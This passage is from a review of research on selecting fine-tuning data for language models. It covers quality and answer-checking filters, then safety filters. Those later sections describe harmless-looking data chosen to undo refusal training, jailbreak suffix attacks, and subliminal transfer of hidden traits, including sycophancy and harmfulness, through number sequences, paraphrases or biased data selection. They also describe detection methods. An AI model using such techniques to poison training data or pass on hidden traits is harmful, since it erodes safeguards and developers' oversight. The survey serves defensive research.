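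The evidence is also limited because all 48 main runs used the same random seed and a tenth of the training data, and none used a random selection for comparison. The groups differed clearly in loss, but their results overlapped heavily when Claude Sonnet 5 graded the models' answers.

### A judge that beat random selection

In January 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues had more success with a model judge in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*. Llama 3 8B answered about 7,500 questions from GSM8K, about 7,500 competition problems from MATH and about 1,000 science questions from GPQA. DeepSeek-V3 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on logic, factual accuracy, consistency with the question, completeness and fluency.

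The researchers also built a filter that needed less compute. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether DeepSeek-V3 would rate an answer at least 4 on each of the five qualities, using the internal activations of a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, as it read the answer. An answer received one point for each quality on which the classifiers predicted a rating of at least 4. The researchers ranked the answers by total score and trained Llama 2 7B on the top 10%, the top 20% and so on up to the full set.

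Both filters generally gave better models than random selection, and the one that needs less compute did about as well as DeepSeek-V3. As the training set grew, accuracy rose, fell as lower-rated answers came in, and rose again once the set was large enough. At some intermediate sizes, random selection did as well as the filters or better. At 100% of the pool, all three methods use the same data, so neither filter can have an advantage.

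This is consistent with the results from large pools, because the conditions favoured the filter. Each pool was hundreds of times smaller than that of Ivison and colleagues and covered one kind of task, so selecting by score couldn't displace chat or reading comprehension examples. At least one of the pools also had many bad answers to remove. DeepSeek-V3 gave 74% of the GPQA answers a 1 or 2 for logic. On GSM8K, 85% got the top rating, which left far fewer bad answers to remove. ToolRM likewise beat random selection on a pool of 16,000 examples in a single field.

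## Reasoning data: whether checking answers helps

In mathematics and programming, a filter can test an answer instead of rating it. Developers train reasoning models on worked solutions, which contain reasoning and a final answer and are usually written by a stronger model called the teacher. The usual filter removes solutions whose final answer fails a check. A program can compare the answer with a reference, or run code on test inputs and check for the expected output (a unit test). If an answer can take many forms, a model can judge whether it matches the reference.

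*Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) had the teacher model QwQ-32B answer 1,800 economics questions and kept the 868 examples (48%) whose final answer matched the reference.

In the medical experiment, this kind of filter made almost no difference to exam scores. Results in other fields are mixed, partly because the filter changes other things about the data besides the number of wrong answers.

### Right answers and wrong steps

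The usual filter checks only the final answer, so it can keep a solution with bad reasoning and remove one that is almost entirely right. A model asked to simplify 16/64 could cross out the 6 in both numbers and get 1/4. The filter would keep this solution because the answer is correct, even though the same method wrongly turns 13/34 into 1/4. Another model, asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5, might count 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5, see that this counts the 10 multiples of 10 twice, and then write 50 + 20 − 10 = 70. The filter would remove this solution, although only the last sum is wrong.

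In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small models only on solutions with wrong answers. On competition mathematics, Gemma 2 2B learned more from a larger model's wrong solutions than from correct solutions written by people. The researchers suggest this is because model-written text is easier for a model to learn from and many of the wrong solutions were only partly flawed.

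That result compares two sources, whereas a filter chooses between right and wrong solutions from the same source. The researchers made this comparison on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained three models on 7,131 correct solutions and, separately, on 7,131 wrong ones. Accuracy was 34% to 38% after training on correct solutions and 16% to 21% after training on wrong ones. The models had solved almost no puzzles before training, so even the wrong solutions helped, but the correct ones helped about twice as much. In practice filtering should help less than this, because an unfiltered dataset already contains many correct solutions.

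### OpenThoughts: answer filters against a random half

*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) contains the most thorough comparison of answer filters. It comes from OpenThoughts, a project to build open training data for reasoning models. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers each for code, mathematics and science, with 16 answers per question. For each filter, they drew 31,600 examples from the answers that remained and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on them. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks covering all three fields.

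| Answers used for training | Code data | Mathematics data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 42.2 | 41.9 | 38.3 |
| Random half | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| Judged correct by GPT-4o mini | 40.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| Agreeing with the majority | 41.3 | 41.0 | 35.7 |
| Chosen by a text classifier | 42.3 | 40.7 | 36.8 |
| Shortest 8 of 16 | 42.0 | 41.1 | 36.2 |
| Longest 8 of 16 | 41.0 | 40.5 | 37.5 |
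| Without long paragraphs | 30.3 | 38.0 | 35.9 |

No filter beat randomly selecting half the answers in all three fields. On the mathematics data, every filter did worse than random selection. On the code data, nearly all did better, but the best only matched training on all the answers. The largest effect came from removing code answers with paragraphs of more than 750 words, which lowered the score by 9.5 points compared with random selection.

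Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of OpenThoughts3, their final dataset of 1.2 million examples, because the benefits were too small to justify discarding data they had already generated. Selecting questions helped much more. Keeping the mathematics questions that drew the longest responses from GPT-4.1 mini gave an average score of 41.9, compared with 35.2 for random questions.

The comparison is weaker evidence against checking answers in general, because neither correctness filter used a reference answer. GPT-4o mini judged whether DeepSeek-R1's response was correct from only the question and the response. It is a much weaker model than DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers had already selected for difficult questions, so it probably misjudged many responses. The majority filter removes a correct answer whenever most of the 16 attempts share the same error.

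The paper's standard errors, mostly 0.3 to 0.5 points, also understate the noise, because they come from testing the same trained model repeatedly and leave out differences between training runs. The paper gives two averages, 42.3 and 38.0, for what appears to be the same code experiment with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. If both are right, repeating an experiment can change the average by more than any of these filters improved it over random selection.

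### Why checking seemed to hurt at 7B and help at 32B

According to Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B*, the developers of the first OpenThoughts dataset ran code against existing test cases and had a model judge compare mathematical answers with known solutions. This cut the dataset from 173,000 examples to 114,000. Guha and colleagues later compared models trained on the filtered and unfiltered versions.

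| Model and training data | Code | Mathematics | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, checked (114,000) | 21.8 | 62.0 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| 7B, unchecked (173,000) | 24.2 | 64.6 | 46.9 | 45.0 |
| 32B, checked (114,000) | 45.8 | 83.7 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| 32B, unchecked (173,000) | 43.8 | 81.4 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

Checking answers appears to have lowered the smaller model's score by 3.1 points and raised the larger model's by 2.4. The training runs also differed in other ways, so these results don't establish that large models are more sensitive to errors.

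The unchecked set was about 50% larger than the checked one, which could explain why the model trained on it did better at 7B. At 32B, the number of updates also differed. OpenThoughts' *OpenThinker-32B* (2025), the checked model's published description, gives a batch size of 96 examples per update. Hugging Face's *OpenThinker-32B-Unverified* gives 384 for the unchecked model. Both models trained for three passes through their data at the same peak learning rate, so the checked model had about 114,000 × 3 / 96 = 3,560 updates and the unchecked one about 173,000 × 3 / 384 = 1,350. The unchecked model may have done worse simply because it was undertrained.

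The science scores are another reason for doubt, because they changed most at both sizes even though the developers didn't check the science answers. Differences in training or noise seem a more likely cause than an indirect effect of removing wrong answers in mathematics and code.

On the five tests listed with the models, the two 7B models score almost the same, averaging 45.4 with checking and 45.9 without. The gap between the 32B models comes almost entirely from a difference of about three problems across two small sets from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The 32B model with checking scored 66.7% on 30 problems from 2024, compared with 60.7% without, and 53.3% on 15 problems from 2025, compared with 44% without.

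A fair test would need a control model trained on a random subset of 114,000 examples with the same batch size. Guha and colleagues ran a comparison like this only for code, with 16,000 examples in each set. They had GPT-4o mini write unit tests for the Python answers and removed the answers that failed. The model trained on the filtered set scored lower on all three programming benchmarks than one trained on random examples, for instance 36.0 against 38.5 on LiveCodeBench. But a wrong test can reject a correct program, so the result also depends on the quality of the tests.

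### Checkers that reject correct answers

A program that checks answers against a reference can still make mistakes, because it has to find the final answer in a long response and recognise that 0.25 and 1/4 are the same number. Guha and colleagues filtered the first OpenThoughts dataset again with Math-Verify, a program that compares mathematical expressions. Math-Verify kept 83,000 examples, while the judge had kept 114,000. The model trained on the smaller set scored 82.2 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and the model trained on the judge's selection scored 89.0. Part of that gap may come from having fewer examples.

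Those scores came from grading the answers with Math-Verify. With an older grading program, the first model scored 55.0 instead of 82.2, so the two programs must have disagreed on at least a quarter of its answers. A filter that used the older program could have thrown away many correct solutions.

Some useful examples have no final answer to check. When the researchers removed questions that ask for a proof, the 7B model's average score fell from 41.9 to 39.4. But the code score fell the most, which is hard to attribute to missing proofs. This may be another noisy result.

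### Losing the hard problems

Even a perfect checker would shift the data toward easy problems. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and the teacher solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. After filtering, hard problems make up 0.3/(0.9 + 0.3) = 25% of the data. If the teacher generates 16 solutions to each problem, each hard problem will very likely keep at least one, but most of the remaining solutions will still be to easy problems.

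*Hint Tuning* (2026) found signs that keeping only correct solutions can lower accuracy. It trained one model on about 1,000 solutions and another on only the 421 with correct answers. The model trained on the larger set scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT, another school mathematics competition, while the model trained on correct solutions scored 43.3% and 33.3%. Filtering mainly removed long solutions to difficult problems. It also removed more than half the data, and the paper doesn't report a model trained on 421 random solutions, so the lower scores may be due to the smaller training set. Each test has 30 problems, so the gaps are two problems on AIME and six on HMMT.

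Another option is to help the teacher when it gets stuck. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), the teacher solved only 768 problems unaided, so keeping only correct solutions would have limited the training data to those problems. The researchers added hints to unsuccessful attempts and trained on those too. They then removed 219 examples in which the teacher had received the strongest hints and still made no progress. Removing them mainly made the trained model more likely to finish its answers. A filter for one specific reasoning fault can therefore fix a problem that checking the final answer would not.

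### Correct solutions with low confidence

Many problems have several correct solutions, and a developer might use a score to choose among them. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a score based on a model's confidence in the final answer, which is the average probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens, given the reasoning before them. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the confidence is 0.8.

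This score works well for picking out correct answers. When Qwen2.5 7B wrote 16 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, choosing the one with the highest confidence gave 72.2% accuracy. Having the same model judge its own solutions gave 64.0%.

For the training test, Qwen2.5 7B wrote 30 solutions to each problem in a training set. The researchers selected the correct solutions with the highest confidence and those with the lowest, then trained Llama 3 8B separately on each selection. The low-confidence solutions produced a clearly better model. This result held when each of three different models calculated the confidence, although all three experiments used the same pool of solutions and the same base model.

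The score that best identified correct answers therefore selected less useful training examples when the answers were already known to be correct. This is likely because very confident solutions are often routine, so the model has less to learn from them. Keeping only the top-scoring examples could then remove the most instructive ones.

This doesn't mean developers should keep low-scoring solutions in general. Without the correctness check, a large share of the least confident solutions would be wrong. The experiment also didn't include a random selection of correct solutions for comparison, so we can't tell whether low confidence helps or high confidence hurts.

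### TailSFT: dropping what the model has already learned

Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, filter examples during training and don't check answers at all. Before training, they record the model's loss on every example, averaged over its tokens. At each step, they compare the current loss with the recorded one and leave out a fixed or gradually changing share of the batch, namely the examples whose loss has fallen most:

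change = current loss − loss before training.

Suppose the loss has fallen from 1.2 to 0.3 on one example and from 0.4 to 0.3 on another. The changes are −0.9 and −0.1, so TailSFT drops the first example, even though the model now predicts both equally well. A dropped example can contribute again later.

The purpose is to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which gets no useful signal from a problem if every attempt fails. The researchers therefore measure both how often a single attempt succeeds and how often at least one of 16 does. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both measures. One that has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any attempt scores 20% on the first measure and 97% on the second.

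Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Olmo 3 7B on one mathematics dataset and three code datasets, with and without TailSFT. The code rows in the table are averages over five programming benchmarks.

| Test | One attempt, standard | One attempt, TailSFT | Within 16, standard | Within 16, TailSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2025 | 3.7% | 4.0% | 15.2% | 18.3% |
| MATH-500, hardest level | 24.8% | 25.2% | 66.4% | 69.2% |
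| OMEGA-500 (mathematics) | 6.6% | 6.5% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| Code, trained on BigCode | 28.6% | 30.6% | 53.5% | 59.8% |
| Code, trained on Magicoder | 32.0% | 31.9% | 56.6% | 61.3% |
| Code, trained on OpenCodeInstruct | 32.8% | 32.1% | 62.0% | 63.0% |

Success within 16 attempts rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of dataset and benchmark, while success on one attempt rose in nine and fell in nine. The gains within 16 attempts were larger for code than for mathematics, where the 3.1-point gain on AIME amounts to about four of 120 problems.

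The researchers also offer a way to predict where TailSFT will help. They estimate how much standard fine-tuning lowers the base model's chance of solving some problems within 16 attempts and how much it raises that chance on others. The losses were larger than the gains in 11 combinations. TailSFT improved ten of these and left the other essentially unchanged.

These comparisons were with standard fine-tuning, not with dropping the same share of each batch at random. Dropping examples, however they are chosen, gives the model less to fit, and that alone might preserve some of the base model's variety.

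After reinforcement learning, the models that began with TailSFT had higher single-attempt accuracy in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. In the three comparisons that used the programming benchmark MBPP+, they had been 0.8 to 2.4 points behind before reinforcement learning. A developer who judged the filter by single-attempt accuracy right after fine-tuning would have rejected it in all three.

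## Safety after fine-tuning: what filters remove and what they miss

The filters so far aim to improve answers, and most of the tests measured answer quality. Chat models also learn to refuse some requests, such as for help with a crime, and fine-tuning can undo part of that training even when nothing in the data looks harmful. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless-looking examples, selected because training on them would change the model in much the same way as training on harmful ones. Attacks on the fine-tuned model succeeded over 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics questions.

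A reward model would probably score many such examples highly, so a high helpfulness score doesn't show that an example is safe to train on.

### How DataShield scores an example

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) first examined how harmless fine-tuning changes a model by comparing the activations of Llama 3 8B (the numbers it computes as it processes text) before and after training. The fine-tuned model still separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but its activations on harmful requests had moved towards those it has when it complies. Apparently, it still detected harmful requests but had become more likely to comply with them.

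DataShield scores each example by how far it would push the model in that direction. The researchers took 100 harmful requests, each with one response that complies and one that refuses. They averaged the activations for each kind of response and subtracted the refusals from the compliant ones, which gives a direction v. They did this at the layer of the network where the two kinds differ most clearly. The risk score of an example is then:

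risk = (h(training response) − h(model's own response)) · v.

Here h is the average activation over a response's tokens. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with v = (0.6, 0.8), and the averages were (3, 2) for the training response and (1, 1) for the model's own. The difference is (2, 1), so the risk is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Generating a response to every prompt would be slow, so the method replaces the average for the model's own response with the activation at the prompt's last token. Scoring 10,000 Alpaca examples took half an hour on one GPU. SEAL, a rival method that has to train a separate ranking model, took 40 hours on two GPUs.

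The scores do predict harm. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 12.75% of the openly harmful requests in the DirectHarm4 test set, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. That rose to 91.00% after training on the 1,000 riskiest examples in Dolly, compared with 37.00% after training on 1,000 random examples and 2.00% after training on the 1,000 with the lowest scores.

Zhang and colleagues also ranked the data with Llama Guard itself, which classifies text by its content. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 Dolly examples it rated riskiest led to 82.50% harmful answers, so the ranking was somewhat informative. But the 1,000 it rated safest still led to 66.75%, far more than random examples did.

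### Removing the riskiest fifth

For the filtering test, the researchers drew 10,000 random examples from Alpaca or Dolly, used each method to remove the riskiest 20%, and trained on the rest. The table shows the percentage of DirectHarm4 requests that received a harmful answer. GradSafe and Bi-Anchoring compare the changes that training on an example would make to the model's weights, while LARF and DataShield compare activations.

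| Filter | Llama 3, Alpaca | Llama 3, Dolly | Llama 3.1, Alpaca | Llama 3.1, Dolly | Qwen2.5, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12.75 | 12.75 | 11.00 | 11.00 | 9.50 |
| No filter | 23.75 | 79.00 | 61.75 | 80.50 | 61.75 |
| GradSafe | 17.75 | 74.25 | 58.25 | 78.75 | 59.75 |
| Bi-Anchoring | 17.75 | 78.50 | 52.00 | 71.50 | 60.25 |
| SEAL | 16.25 | 66.75 | 42.50 | 53.75 | 43.75 |
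| LARF | 15.00 | 62.50 | 39.50 | 50.25 | 34.75 |
| DataShield | 14.25 | 60.00 | 32.50 | 47.00 | 26.75 |

The GradSafe and Bi-Anchoring results for Llama 3 on Dolly are doubtful because the paper prints the same figures for Qwen2.5 on Dolly on all three of its safety tests. The table therefore omits Qwen2.5 on Dolly.

DataShield had the lowest rate in every column, though its lead over LARF was sometimes small. The experiment had no control that removed examples at random, but GradSafe removed just as many examples and often had little effect, so having less data can't explain most of the improvement.

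The filter's success depended heavily on the dataset. With Llama 3, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the rate of harmful answers by 11 points, and the filter prevented 9.5 of them. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised the rate by 66.25 points, and the filter prevented only 19, so the model still gave harmful answers 60.00% of the time. The 80% of the data that remained after filtering was evidently enough to cause most of the increase. A developer who ranks examples for removal still has to work out how many to remove.

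The filtering test also doesn't measure whether the trained models were still useful. This is a serious gap because the high-risk Dolly examples had longer responses and more often involved brainstorming or open questions, while the low-risk ones were mostly classification, extraction and questions about a given passage. A developer who applies only DataShield could therefore end up with a safer model that is worse at open questions. Quality filters often favour long responses, so they may well keep examples that a safety filter would remove.

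### SafeTulu: the missing controls

An October 2026 study by Reddy and colleagues used a much larger dataset and included both a random control and tests of usefulness. They started with the 939,343 examples behind Tülu 3 and computed a compressed gradient for each, which describes how training on that example would change a small model's weights. They compared these gradients with those of 43,469 prompts with unsafe responses and removed the 20% of examples that matched most closely. They called the result SafeTulu.

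For comparison, they removed either a random 20%, the 20% that a Qwen3 8B judge rated least safe, or the 20% that Bi-Anchoring ranked riskiest. The table shows how often an automated attack got a harmful answer by adding a specially chosen string of characters to a harmful request. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
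|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random removal | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Model judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| Bi-Anchoring | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

For the three small models, filtering with the judge gave almost the same results as not filtering. SafeTulu had the lowest attack rate for all four models, and scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. But for the 8B model, removing examples at random lowered the attack rate by 2.0 points, so the choice of examples accounts for only 2.7 points of the 4.7-point drop. The paper doesn't report attack rates for the models before they were trained on Tülu 3, so we can't tell how much of the damage the filter prevented.

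The judge may have done poorly partly because it removed data that teach safety. It discarded 33% and 44% of two collections about harmful requests, which include many refusals. But the gradient filter removed similar shares (39% and 41%) and still helped, so the loss of these data can't be the whole explanation.

A text rule probably couldn't replace these scores. Zhang and colleagues found that risky responses were longer, but the examples that Reddy and colleagues removed were clearly shorter than the rest in six of the 11 largest parts of Tülu 3. The removed examples also included more failed attempts to run code and more simple arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive because they didn't test whether removing only such examples makes a model safer.

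### Traits with no visible trace

At least some of the risky examples in DataShield's tests contained hints of risk that a reader could notice. One high-risk Dolly response, for example, explains how to fake a fever to stay home from school. In subliminal learning, the data contains no such hints. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a student model can acquire a trait of its teacher from data unrelated to that trait. When a teacher that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, a student trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls. Harmful tendencies can spread in the same way.

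Developers rarely fine-tune on random numbers, but they often have a model reword existing text. Gisler, He and Qiu tested this kind of rewording in *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (March 2026), with GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. Teachers with a favourite animal paraphrased sentences on unrelated subjects. A model judge had to rate each paraphrase above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness, and a keyword filter removed any mention of the trait. A second judge later rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases it checked.

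Students of the dolphin-loving teacher named the dolphin as their favourite 19.1 percentage points more often than a control student trained on an equal number of paraphrases from a teacher without a favourite animal. The effect was 11.1 points for eagles, only two to three points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. The dolphin effect was almost as large (18.1 points) when the sentences were openly hostile to dolphins. The researchers found few small differences in meaning when they inspected flagged paraphrases, but no person checked whether the rest were faithful, so such differences could explain part of the effect.

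The study only covers cases where the teacher and student are the same model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that transfer is strongest in such pairs and weak between different models. Some experiments found stronger transfer between different models, but follow-up work attributes this to subtle hints of the trait in the text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for why transfer is weak between different models. It argues that the student learns a fixed shift in its activations that imitates the teacher's preference. The same shift would mean something else in a model with different weights.

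The training method also affects how strongly a student picks up its teacher's preferences. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, a fully fine-tuned student named the teacher's favourite animal 3% of the time. A student trained on the same data with the smallest version of LoRA did so 87% of the time, even though LoRA changes less of the model.

Selecting data can also pass on a trait, even when the selecting model and the trained model are unrelated. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) trained five models on ordinary preference pairs that a biased model had selected. All five became more sycophantic or more harmful, depending on the bias, than models trained on random pairs, although four were unrelated to the selecting model. The bias was deliberate and strong, but a reward model or judge with an unwanted leaning could presumably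 pass some of it on through the examples it keeps.

### Looking for the responsible data

Gradients might help identify problematic training examples when the text shows nothing wrong. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with attribution methods, which estimate how much each training example pushed a model towards a given behaviour. The tests covered three student models with three animals each.

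For Qwen2.5 3B and dogs, training on the 30% of examples that the best method scored highest had as much effect as training on all of them, and students trained on the lowest-scoring examples named dogs less often than the original model did. The method worked less well for elephants on the same model. For Olmo 3 7B, ranking whole examples gave almost no useful signal except with dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues couldn't explain why the results varied so much.

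Blocking training on individual tokens worked better than dropping whole examples, probably because a few tokens scattered across many examples carry most of the signal. Nearly all data filters remove whole examples, so they are poorly suited to this problem. Attribution also requires a developer to know which trait to look for.

Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, needs no such knowledge and works before training. It searches for the hidden instruction s that makes the responses in a dataset most predictable:

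find the s that minimises the average of −log p(response | prompt, s).

On number sequences from animal-loving teachers, the average loss was 0.523 with no instruction and 0.410 with the teacher's actual instruction. SALVE's instructions reached 0.437 and named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The method was much less reliable when the researchers biased the teacher by changing its activations instead of giving it an instruction. On the selected preference pairs, it described the hidden trait clearly for some models and missed it for others. False alarms were rare, because random pairs almost always produced generic descriptions.

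*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) introduces STIFLE, a method that uses the trained weights instead. It fine-tunes the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. A trait should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the skills the model learns vary from task to task. STIFLE therefore emphasizes consistent changes, roughly by dividing the average change in each direction by its variance.

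Suppose three training runs move the weights by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along the trait's direction and by 2, 6 and 10 along a skill's direction. The average is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so the skill dominates. The variances are about 0.0067 and 10.7, and dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill.

Exaggerating the change STIFLE found made the model mention the teacher's animal in answers to unrelated questions, which reveals the trait to someone who didn't know about it. Subtracting the change removed the preference and left task performance about the same. The experiments covered only animal preferences in one model, Qwen2.5 7B. STIFLE would probably miss a trait that appears only in certain situations, because it relies on the trait being consistent. It also returns a direction even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the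 result.

### Checking the trained model and its teacher

Other methods examine a single trained model and don't need its training data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that translating the change in a student's weights into words identified the trait of nearly every student tested. These traits were single concepts, such as an animal or a colour. The concept alone can also mislead, since students of a cat-hating teacher named a cat as an animal they love almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (39% and 42%, against 8% for the original model).

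In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), an automatic check that didn't know the trait detected single-word traits, such as a favourite animal, almost perfectly in trained student models, but it couldn't detect or identify a broader behaviour. A tendency to deceive or to help with crimes is more like the broader behaviour, so a clean result from such a check is weak evidence that a model is safe.

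Developers can test for known risks by giving the model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, but this won't reveal traits that nobody thought to test for. Using this comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3 gave harmful answers 60.00% of the time after fine-tuning on data that had passed their own filter.

Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data come from and testing the model that generated them for unwanted traits. The effects of biased selection are a reason to also record and test the model that filtered the data. These records matter most when developers train a model on the output of its own earlier versions, as Meta did with Llama 3, because the teacher and student are then closely related.
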